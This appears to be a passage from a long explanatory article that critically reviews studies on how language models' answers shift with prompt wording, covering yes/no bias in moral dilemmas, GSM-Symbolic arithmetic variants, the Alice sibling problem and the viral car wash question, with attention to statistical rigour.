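To test the effect of wording alone, the two prompts had to mean the same thing, and they did not. The first told the models to use both effect size and statistical evidence. The second told them to rank "PRIMARILY by effect size" and to use the p-value only to break ties or near-ties. Riasat calls the prompts "semantically equivalent" at one point but later concedes that they may have set different priorities.

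A model that follows instructions should change its list when the criterion changes, and Gemini may have done so. On an earlier, almost identical version of the first prompt, its list matched the 20 genes with the lowest adjusted p-values. If it then ranked by effect size, as the second prompt required, we would expect a very different list. GPT-5.2's list for that earlier version shared only five genes with the p-value ranking. The model may already have given effect size most of the weight, in which case the second prompt changed little. The first prompt didn't specify how to weigh the two criteria, so neither reading was wrong.

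Claude's perfect score is probably the worst result of the three. In another ranking task, it listed 20 gene names per run that were not in the data. When the models had to list every gene below a strict threshold, none qualified, but Claude's score of zero implies that it named some anyway. Its two identical lists may therefore have consisted of the same invented names. The paper doesn't rule out that Claude never received the data in a usable form, which would lead to much the same behaviour.

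The models are fairly recent, but the study used one dataset and one pair of prompts. A better test of wording would rephrase or reorder the first prompt's sentences without changing its criterion.

### Moral dilemmas and the answer "no"

Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Anyone who answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help should answer "yes" when asked whether to stay on it. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" either way, so their advice depended on how the question was worded.

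The researchers compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all models from 2023 or 2024. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The second, with 474 people, reworded moral dilemmas to separate omission bias, a preference for doing nothing that people also have, from a preference for the word "no". If "yes" always meant acting, either bias would lead a model to answer "no", so the researchers also needed questions in which "yes" meant not acting.

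A model that answered "no" 70% of the time whatever the question would help the roommate in 30% of runs when asked about leaving and in 70% when asked about staying. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, in which the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

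The two roommate questions are true opposites, but some of the Reddit ones may not have been. 404 Media describes them as asking whether the writer was in the wrong for doing something, and whether the writer would be in the wrong for not doing it. Somebody who thinks both choices are acceptable can consistently answer "no" to both. But if this fully explained the models' answers, people's answers should have shifted much more than they did.

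Changing which option requires action changes the situation as well as the wording, since leaving a job that helps others is a different act from taking one. The omission results therefore need to be compared with people's answers. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing, and about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

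#### Framing effects in people

Other changes in wording do affect people's judgements. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they described the same programme in terms of the 400 people who would die, only 22% chose it. This 50-point shift is far larger than any model's average shift between the two wordings of the Reddit dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues therefore showed that models respond to one kind of wording change that barely affects people, but not that people's moral judgements are stable.

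#### Where the bias comes from

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a fourth study, which compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had trained to be a chatbot showed both biases. The version without this training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from chatbot training, at least in this one family of models.

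Other work from 2025 also found that the form of the answer matters. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share acquiescence bias, the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. It found that they lean towards "no" instead, even where "no" means agreement. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) showed that simply relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about the morals of language models did not hold up.

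### Moral dilemmas with newer models

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, took 19 of Cheung and colleagues' stories unchanged, adapted one more, and gave them to ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In each story, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Huang asked about that option in two prompts, identical except that one used "Do you APPROVE" and the other "Do you OPPOSE".

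Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model endorses the option when "yes" means endorsing it, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋ and *z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

Here *b* measures the effect of the wording, and *z* measures the model's view with that effect cancelled out. If *p*₊ is 0.95 and *p*₋ is 0.85, *b* is only 0.10 and *z* is 0.80, a clear view in favour. If *p*₊ is 0.05 and *p*₋ is 0.95, *b* is −0.90 and *z* is 0. Such a model answers "no" to nearly everything, so no view can be inferred from its answers.

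Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning came close to this extreme, with an average *b* of −0.91. Part of the effect came from the word order in the instruction "Answer ONLY with yes or no". By also testing "no or yes", Huang divided the −0.91 into −0.70 for the word itself and −0.21 for its position. Reversing the order changes the sign of the position effect, so *b* would be −0.49. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a *b* of −0.74, although Huang could not score all the replies from either Claude model. *b* was close to zero for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning (0.01) and GPT-5.6 Luna (−0.08).

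Huang gives three reasons why neutrality does not explain the results, although somebody with no opinion could consistently neither approve nor oppose. First, the models committed to one option 97.5% of the time when they could answer in their own words. Second, the word's effect largely disappeared when the permitted answers were arbitrary labels instead of "yes" and "no", which should make no difference to a model that is neutral about the dilemma. Third, the word influenced Sonnet 4.5 more than ten times as strongly as GPT-5.4 mini, although both models, run without reasoning, were close to neutral on nearly all the dilemmas.

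The effect was largest on dilemmas where a model's numerical ratings of the two options were nearly equal. Where the ratings clearly favoured one option, the model usually gave the same verdict under both wordings. A small average *b* can therefore mean either that wording has little influence or that few of the dilemmas were close. GPT-5.4 mini's low score is good evidence that wording has little influence on it, because 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close for that model.

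Reasoning reduced the largest effects. When Sonnet 4.5 could write a chain of thought, its *b* moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Haiku 4.5's moved 0.31 closer. But asking for reasoning does not guarantee it. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning on 99.1% of prompts.

GPT-5.6 Luna's low score was also less reassuring than it looked. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, Luna, run without reasoning, favoured whichever letter stood for "yes", with an effect of 0.42. But the effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question in Cheung and colleagues' style instead of swapping one verb.

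Letting the models answer in their own words avoided most of these problems. Two LLM judges from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions in these replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The decisions also matched the models' ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. Huang collected no new human answers, so the study does not show whether people would also shift between "approve" and "oppose".

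## School arithmetic with changed numbers and added sentences

A researcher can change the numbers in a school arithmetic problem and calculate the new answer. A model with a general method for the problem should be able to solve the new version too. This test leaves less room for dispute than rewording a medical or moral question, where people can often disagree about whether the answer should change.

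The best-known test of this idea is *GSM-Symbolic*, which Apple published in October 2024. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, the collection of school problems used in early work on chains of thought, and generated 50 new versions of each.

### From a problem to a template

In one of the original problems, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, so the tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls.

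Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced Sophie's name, the nephew and the numbers with variables. If there are *x* blocks, *y* animals and *z* rings, the answer is always *total* − (*x* + *y* + *z*). A program then drew values from fixed ranges. For example, one version could have 70 blocks, 40 animals, 60 rings and 300 toys in total, which makes the answer 130. The researchers checked ten versions of each template by hand.

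The researchers tested 25 models using chain-of-thought prompts that contained eight worked examples. All but two always picked the most probable next word, so random sampling could not explain why those 23 models solved one version of a problem and failed another. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original problems | New names | New numbers | Both |
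|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3 medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathstral, 7 billion | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names did not lower these models' scores. Changing both names and numbers lowered the scores of four of them by 6 to 8 points, but Llama 3's score did not drop, and GPT-4o's went only from 95.0% to 94.9%.

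Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models imitate the steps of solutions in their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also suggested a different explanation, contamination, meaning that the original problems were in the training data. Contamination would not show that a model solved the new problems in the wrong way. Gemma 2 still solved 79% of problems that were probably not in its training data.

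### Chance and larger numbers

Each model's score on the original problems comes from only 100 questions. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov asked how much of the decline could be chance. If a model answers each of *N* questions correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the variance of its number of correct answers is

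*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For 100 questions and *p* = 0.79, the standard deviation is √16.6, or 4.1 questions. Gemma 2's scores on the 50 sets of new problems had a standard deviation of 3.0, smaller than this, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had found the variation striking. By the same reasoning, a score of 87 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79% to 92%, which just includes Gemma's 79.1% on the new problems.

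When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful because the basic versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have exactly the same scores on the new problems as their chat versions, although their scores on the original problems differ by 17 and 13 points. Somebody probably copied the wrong row into the table.

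A small decline may be real even if it is not significant for most models. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of one when they compared seven models from different families together.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again, so they had a result for every question. They could therefore allow for some templates being harder than others:

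log [P(correct) / P(wrong)] = α*ₜ* + β*v*

Here α*ₜ* is the model's baseline on template *t*, and *v* is 0 for the original problem and 1 for a new version. A negative β means the model does worse on new versions of the same problem. They refitted the equation 2,000 times on random selections of templates to estimate the uncertainty in β. The change was significant at the 5% level for 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so at least some of these models were really affected.

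The new versions also tend to contain larger numbers. In the Sophie template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original problem, which has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a problem by adding their base-10 logarithms. Sophie's original problem scores 5.1, and the version with 300 toys scores 7.7. When they added this measure to the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

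Mirzadeh and colleagues checked whether larger numbers led to more arithmetic mistakes. In Gemma 2's written solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct for the original GSM8K problems and 98.3% for the new versions. If a typical solution has four equations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic mistakes would then explain about 2 points of Gemma's 8-point drop.

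Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the solutions in the worked examples, for instance as computer code. For five of the eight models, the drop from old to new problems was not significant with any of the four new kinds of prompt. The drop therefore depended partly on the prompt.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They think a true reasoner who can solve Sophie's problem will always solve it whatever name she is given, so its success is not like a series of coin tosses. Gemma 2 did not meet this standard, but neither would a solver who has the right method and occasionally slips. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people hardly ever slip on such easy problems, but they did not test any people.

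### Oliver's kiwis

The researchers also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a harder version, the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills above $10 are reduced by 25%, so the same call costs $18. With two extra conditions like these, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.0%, and Gemma 2's fell from 79.1% to 41.8%. Most people would also make more mistakes on the longer problems.

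GPT-4o's accuracy fell far more when problems included extra information that should not affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues called this test GSM-NoOp, because the added clause requires no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has.

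On Sunday he picked 2 × 44 = 88 kiwis, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The five small kiwis count toward that total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 both subtracted them from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

| Model | GSM8K | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 83.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 89.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 63.1% |
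| o1-mini | 95.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 94.9% | 77.4% |

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse, with drops that chance cannot explain. They considered this the most interesting part of the study.

### Was the added clause really irrelevant?

A person who mentions that five kiwis are small usually has a reason. A model might subtract them because the remark suggests that the questioner doesn't want them counted, rather than because it has misunderstood subtraction. This explanation is more plausible for some problems than for others. In another problem, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The loaves cost $60 more, but the word "if" suggests that the donation matters. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39.

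A third mistake is harder to excuse. The problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid a year earlier.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the objection directly with a rerun in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses in the style of the three published examples, and 945 of the new clauses were usable. With these clauses added, the models' scores fell almost as much as in the original study.

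GPT-5.5 then checked whether each of the 945 clauses was truly irrelevant, and accepted only 117. It rejected a clause about a later review that found three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to be worth two points, which plausibly changes the player's total. It accepted one about days off in February, in a problem about a later month. On the 117 accepted problems, the models' scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

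The GPT-4o version tested was the one current when Apple published its study, and it too had no clear drop on the accepted problems. The smaller effect therefore came from the choice of problems, not from progress in the models.

The rerun used only 117 problems, so a model that gets 95% right has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the result rules out a drop of 30 points but not one of 3. A language model also decided which clauses were irrelevant, and it may have tended to accept the ones that models find easy to ignore. When Claude Opus judged the clauses, it accepted 36% of them, compared with 12% for the first model, and the two agreed only modestly. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, which makes the result more convincing. However, no people judged the clauses or solved the problems. Without Apple's own problems, nobody can count how many of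 them were ambiguous.

One of Apple's experiments also counts against the idea that models were only guessing what the questioner wanted. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight problems with irrelevant clauses into the prompt, each with a solution that ignored the clause. A reader unsure whether to use such details should have learned from these examples to ignore them. But Llama 3's accuracy hardly changed (19.2%, compared with 18.6%), and Phi-3 medium's fell from 29.4% to 22.6%.

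In another experiment, the eight examples were versions of the same problem without the added clause, so a model could get the right answer by repeating their steps with new numbers. Llama 3 and Phi-3 medium still gained only about a point. Two weaker models improved much more, Gemma 2B from 4.7% to 48.3% and Mistral 7B from 16.2% to 62.5%. The weaker models may have copied the steps, while the stronger ones used the clause. If so, the stronger models failed because they did not follow the pattern in the examples, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only match patterns.

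### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

A second group of researchers, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), chose a problem with small numbers and no irrelevant clause. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, they told models that Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and asked how many sisters her brother has. They call this the "Alice in Wonderland" problem.

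If all the children have the same parents, a brother's sisters are all the girls in the family, Alice and her *M* sisters, so the answer is *M* + 1. The number of brothers makes no difference. This table shows the four variations, with the results of two wrong methods.

| Variation | Correct answer: *M* + 1 | Leaving out Alice: *M* | Adding up her siblings: *N* + *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 | 6 | 9 |
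| 2: 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3: 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4: 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In variation 3, a model that wrongly adds brothers and sisters gets the right answer by accident. Nezhurina and colleagues found similar accidentally correct answers among the weaker models' replies and marked them as wrong.

GPT-4 answered each variation 60 times. It was almost always right on variation 4 and almost always wrong on variation 3. This happened with each of three kinds of prompt, including one with an instruction to think carefully and one that allowed only the final answer. With 60 trials, random sampling would rarely move a success rate by more than 13 points, so it cannot explain the difference between the two variations.

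GPT-4o was right 59% of the time on average across the variations, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models from 2023 and 2024 scored below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

#### Control problems

The models might have failed because they could not handle family relationships or add 1. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore kept the description of Alice's family and asked easier questions:

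- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (*N*)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (*N* + *M*)
- How many girls are there in total? (*M* + 1)

Models that had almost always failed the original problem did well on all three, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The last question is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original. The models could count the girls, including Alice, but often failed to identify those girls as her brother's sisters.

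#### Confident wrong explanations

Wrong answers often came with a persuasive explanation and assurances that the solution was correct, so a user could not rely on the model's tone to judge whether an answer was right.

Asking several times and taking the most common answer would not have helped either, because the most common answer was wrong on the variations with low success rates.

### Testing for a general method

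A model whose success rate is near 0 on one variation of the Alice problem and near 1 on another can't always be calculating *M* + 1 with only random slips. If it slipped in a share *e* of its attempts, its success rate would be 1 − *e* on every variation. The arithmetic is trivial in every variation, unlike in some of Apple's templates, because the numbers never exceed 7. The solution also stays the same length, unlike in puzzles that grow in size.

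Nezhurina and colleagues found fully correct reasoning in some of GPT-4's replies, so the swings do not show that it lacked a correct method. It may have had both a correct method and a wrong one, with details of the prompt affecting which it used. That would still make it unreliable, but in a different way from a model that had only memorised answers.

The variations differ in word order as well as in numbers. Variations 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, and variations 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. GPT-4's best and worst results therefore came from variations that differ in both. Neither difference should affect the accuracy of a model with a general method, but the test does not show which one mattered.

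The variations of a harder problem about circles of colleagues differed in only one number. The reasoning model o1-preview was right less than 60% of the time on one variation and more than 80% on another. If each rate comes from about 30 trials, the minimum in the study, chance alone would produce a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst of six variations. This result is much weaker evidence than the GPT-4 result.

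Equal success rates across the variations would not prove that a model has a general method. A model that always leaves Alice out of the count would score zero on every variation, and one that had memorised the four answers would score 100%. Nezhurina and colleagues say the small variety of their problems is a key limitation. They also say that adults and arguably even children can easily solve the Alice problem, but their main experiments did not test people.

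#### Training on similar problems

Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved all four variations almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it often failed a similar problem. In one version, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers. Alice therefore has seven brothers, because Bob is also her brother.

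The researchers suspected that the original problem had entered Claude's training data. To see whether this could explain the pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples made from the Alice template. Its success rate rose from near zero to near 100% on most variations. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did poorly on the problem with both children.

This shows that training on a template can produce Claude's pattern of results, but not that it did so in Claude's case. Llama had learned something that worked for different numbers and another name, so it had not simply memorised single answers, but what it had learned was too narrow to cover a slightly different family. A good score on old templates with new numbers is therefore not enough to show that a model has a more general method. To test for that, researchers need templates that are not in the training data.

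#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models did better, but accuracy still varied widely for most of those tested. In one version, Alice has male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters, and everyone is friends with everyone else. DeepSeek-R1 solved this version 59% of the time and o1-mini 53%. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, did far worse.

High scores on harder benchmarks did not guarantee success on these problems. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on R1's chains of thought, solved 94% of the competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark but only 0.3% of the problems about friends. It was consistently wrong, so sensitivity to particular numbers does not explain its failure. The strongest models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% on the problem about friends and two harder ones, and their accuracy varied little.

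The newest of these models, o3-mini, dates from January 2025. Current models would probably do much better, but the Alice problem and Apple's templates are now public, so a high score could come from training on them. Bao and colleagues' computer-generated logical rules are a fresher test of the same kind, and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes on them in any order.

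## The car wash question

A question that spread across social media in February 2026 leaves out the fact that decides the answer. A Mastodon user told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash, so the sensible answer is to drive.

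Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, asked 53 of them the question. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that 42 chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive" when each model answered once. Opper then asked every model ten more times.

| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
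| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Of these 530 answers, 106 (20%) were right, almost the same as the 21% on the single run. But the single run was misleading for some models. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong in all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right in six of its ten.

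The models also had to give reasons. Those that chose walking usually wrote that the distance was short and that walking would save fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash, but still recommended walking. Sonar answered correctly once, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the later runs it gave the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. A model can evidently answer "drive" without considering that the car has to be there.

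Wunderlich ends by recommending the kind of service Opper sells, so the survey is partly an advertisement. Its design is simple, though, and Opper published the data from every run.

### How people answered

Opper also had a polling company, Rapidata, put the same question and two options to 10,000 people. Only 71.5% chose "drive", the correct answer, although Wunderlich writes at the start of the article that any human instinctively knows it.

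People still did better than 46 of the 53 models. (Wunderlich gives the number as 48, but lists seven models that did better than people.) GPT-5's score of 70% is close to people's 71.5%, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-5 answered the question ten times and got it right seven times, so its score shows how often a single model was right. Each person answered only once, so 71.5% is the share of people who got it right, and we don't know whether they would have changed their answers if asked ten times.

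Some participants may have clicked without thinking, but 57% of them would have had to click at random for this to explain every answer other than "drive". It seems more likely that many people made the same mistake as the models or understood the question differently.

### Is the question ambiguous?

The question does not specify where the car is. People rarely ask whether to do something that would defeat their purpose, so a listener might assume that walking is a real option, perhaps because the car is already at the car wash. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says such puzzles test whether a model can work out what a user intends, and asks what people are trying to achieve with them.

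The models' reasons do not fit this explanation well. If a model had assumed that the car was already at the car wash, its answer should have mentioned this, since the user would then have no car to drive. Instead, the models compared walking and driving as if both were possible.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested the effect of supplying the missing fact, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of the question with the distance changed to 100 metres. Without extra information, the model was wrong in all 20 runs. When the prompt stated that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, it was right in 6 of 20. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the ambiguity probably caused some of the errors. But the model was still wrong in 70% of runs when the prompt stated where the car was.

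### The frame problem

Jo compares the car wash question to the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem arose in programs that reasoned with formal logic. If a person walks to a car wash, the person's location changes, but the car's location, its colour and the price of a wash do not. A logic program can't assume this. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, its designers might have to write up to 100,000 statements about what each action leaves unchanged.

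People later used the name more broadly for the problem of knowing which of countless unstated facts matter in a situation. The car wash question is an example of this broader problem. (In the narrower literature, the unstated conditions that an action depends on, such as having the car present, belong to what McCarthy later called the qualification problem.)

Language models do not need a designer to write down that a parked car stays where it is. When Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in answer to the bare question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up was a strong hint. But the model could use the fact once the hint had drawn attention to it, so its failure resembles inert knowledge in people.

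### Measuring the pull of a short distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly distance and purpose each affected the answer. They first published the paper in March 2026 and later extended it. Their method needs access to a model's probabilities, so they used seven models that anyone can download. They added the word "Final:" after each prompt and compared the probabilities of the next word being "WALK" or "DRIVE":

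*s* = log P(WALK) − log P(DRIVE)

A positive score means that "WALK" is more probable than "DRIVE", and a negative score means the reverse. With natural logarithms, a score of 2 means that "WALK" is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable.

The researchers phrased the question six ways, with the car wash 100 metres away. Six of the seven models gave "WALK" a higher probability than "DRIVE" for every phrasing. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, which means "WALK" was between 9 and about a million times as probable as "DRIVE". Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured "DRIVE" on average, with a score of −2.4.

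The results were similar for filling up at a gas station and replacing a flat tyre. The tyre question is a poor one, however, because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea. Li and colleagues give driving on a flat tyre elsewhere in the paper as an example of a plan that violates a precondition.

#### The same effect, two different answers

They then changed the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they used going out for coffee, which does not require the car. If the need to have the car there determined the answer, the car wash score should stay below zero at every distance. But in all seven models, both scores fell as the distance grew, and the car wash score averaged 2.0 to 10.1 lower than the coffee score.

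Two of the models show why an effect of this kind may or may not change the answer. Here are their scores at 10 metres:

| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Going for coffee | +8.4 | +0.9 |
| Average effect of going to the car wash instead | −2.9 | −2.5 |
| Expected score for the car wash | +5.5 | −1.6 |
| Measured score for the car wash | +4.9 | −2.1 |
| Preferred answer for the car wash | Walk | Drive |

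For coffee, Qwen3-32B makes "WALK" about 4,400 times as probable as "DRIVE". Subtracting 2.9 from the score divides this ratio by 18, so "WALK" is still about 245 times as probable. GPT-OSS-120B makes "WALK" only 2.5 times as probable for coffee, so an effect of almost the same size is enough to reverse its answer. Qwen3-32B first made "DRIVE" more probable than "WALK" at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for coffee.

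Li and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the trip shifts the decision without determining it, and the evidence for this is strong for the six models that prefer walking. Their description of the shift as roughly constant is less accurate. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances. They also report correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the car wash and coffee curves, but these don't show that the shift is constant, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be highly correlated even if the gap between them changes.

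Li and colleagues also argue that GPT-OSS-120B gets the car wash right only because its preference for walking is weak. But at short distances it favoured walking for coffee and driving for the car wash, as a sensible person would. Its car wash score perhaps should have stayed the same as distance increased, and it became more negative instead. A person might also feel more certain about driving to a car wash 10 kilometres away than to one across the road, though, without having forgotten the car.

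These scores may not match the answers users see. In Opper's survey, where models gave reasons and chose an option, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" in only one of ten runs.

### Models that choose the car anyway

A model that always recommends driving would get a perfect score on the car wash question. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, the user has to move either a couch, which requires a vehicle, or a lamp, which they can carry.

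Let *p*ₐ be the probability that a model chooses the more demanding option when a hidden requirement calls for it, and *p*ᵣ the probability that it chooses this option when the requirement is gone. Their measure, selectivity, is

*S* = *p*ₐ − *p*ᵣ

A model that always chooses the vehicle has a *p*ₐ of 1 and a *p*ᵣ of 1, so its selectivity is 0. This table shows July 2026 results for five of the ten models. The last column covers the 16 pairs most like the car wash question, in which an object has to be at the destination.

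| | *p*ₐ | *p*ᵣ | *S* | *p*ₐ when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden requirement, but it often acted as if one applied when it did not. All ten models made this second mistake more often than the first. Some models still did badly on questions like the car wash one. When the user wanted new tyres fitted to a car at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

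Selectivity gives both mistakes equal weight, although they have different consequences. Walking to a car wash means the car can't be washed, while driving a short distance to buy a gift card only wastes a little fuel, and some people would prefer to drive. The human figures are also too favourable, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed.

The car wash scenario is not among the final 100. Its label appears in a list of 15 scenarios that failed the checks with human raters even after a rewrite. The paper doesn't give the reason. The raters may have disagreed about the original question or the version without the requirement, or they may have found the wording unnatural.

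### Instructions that fix the answer

Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, and noticed that it had answered "drive" when ordinary chatbots answered "walk". To find out why, Jo tested parts of its prompt separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Added to the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
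| The role and the STAR method | 17 |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background about the situation | 20 |

STAR is a method for answering interview questions by describing the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in the 17 right answers, and as something the person had to do in the three wrong ones. Jo concludes that stating the goal first makes the requirement explicit, so the rest of the answer can build on it.

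That is plausible, but Jo did not compare STAR with a plain instruction to think step by step, so any writing before the answer might have helped as much. The differences between 17, 19 and 20 right answers could be due to chance.

#### The same instruction in a longer prompt

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) is a follow-up using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The short STAR prompt produced the right answer in all 100 runs. Jo then used InterviewMate's full prompt, which contains the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user's profile in the prompt, and in 6 of 20 with another's.

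The long prompt also told the model to "Lead with specifics", and Jo argues that this made it give its answer before reasoning. In a separate trial, a reply began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, noted that the user had to drive the car to the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

The main results only partly support this explanation. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be there, so the right reasoning was missing rather than late. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned it and five of those still failed, as Jo's explanation would predict. The long prompt also cast the model as a job interview candidate, which may have affected how it read the question. Jo did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so the model might have scored 100% anyway.

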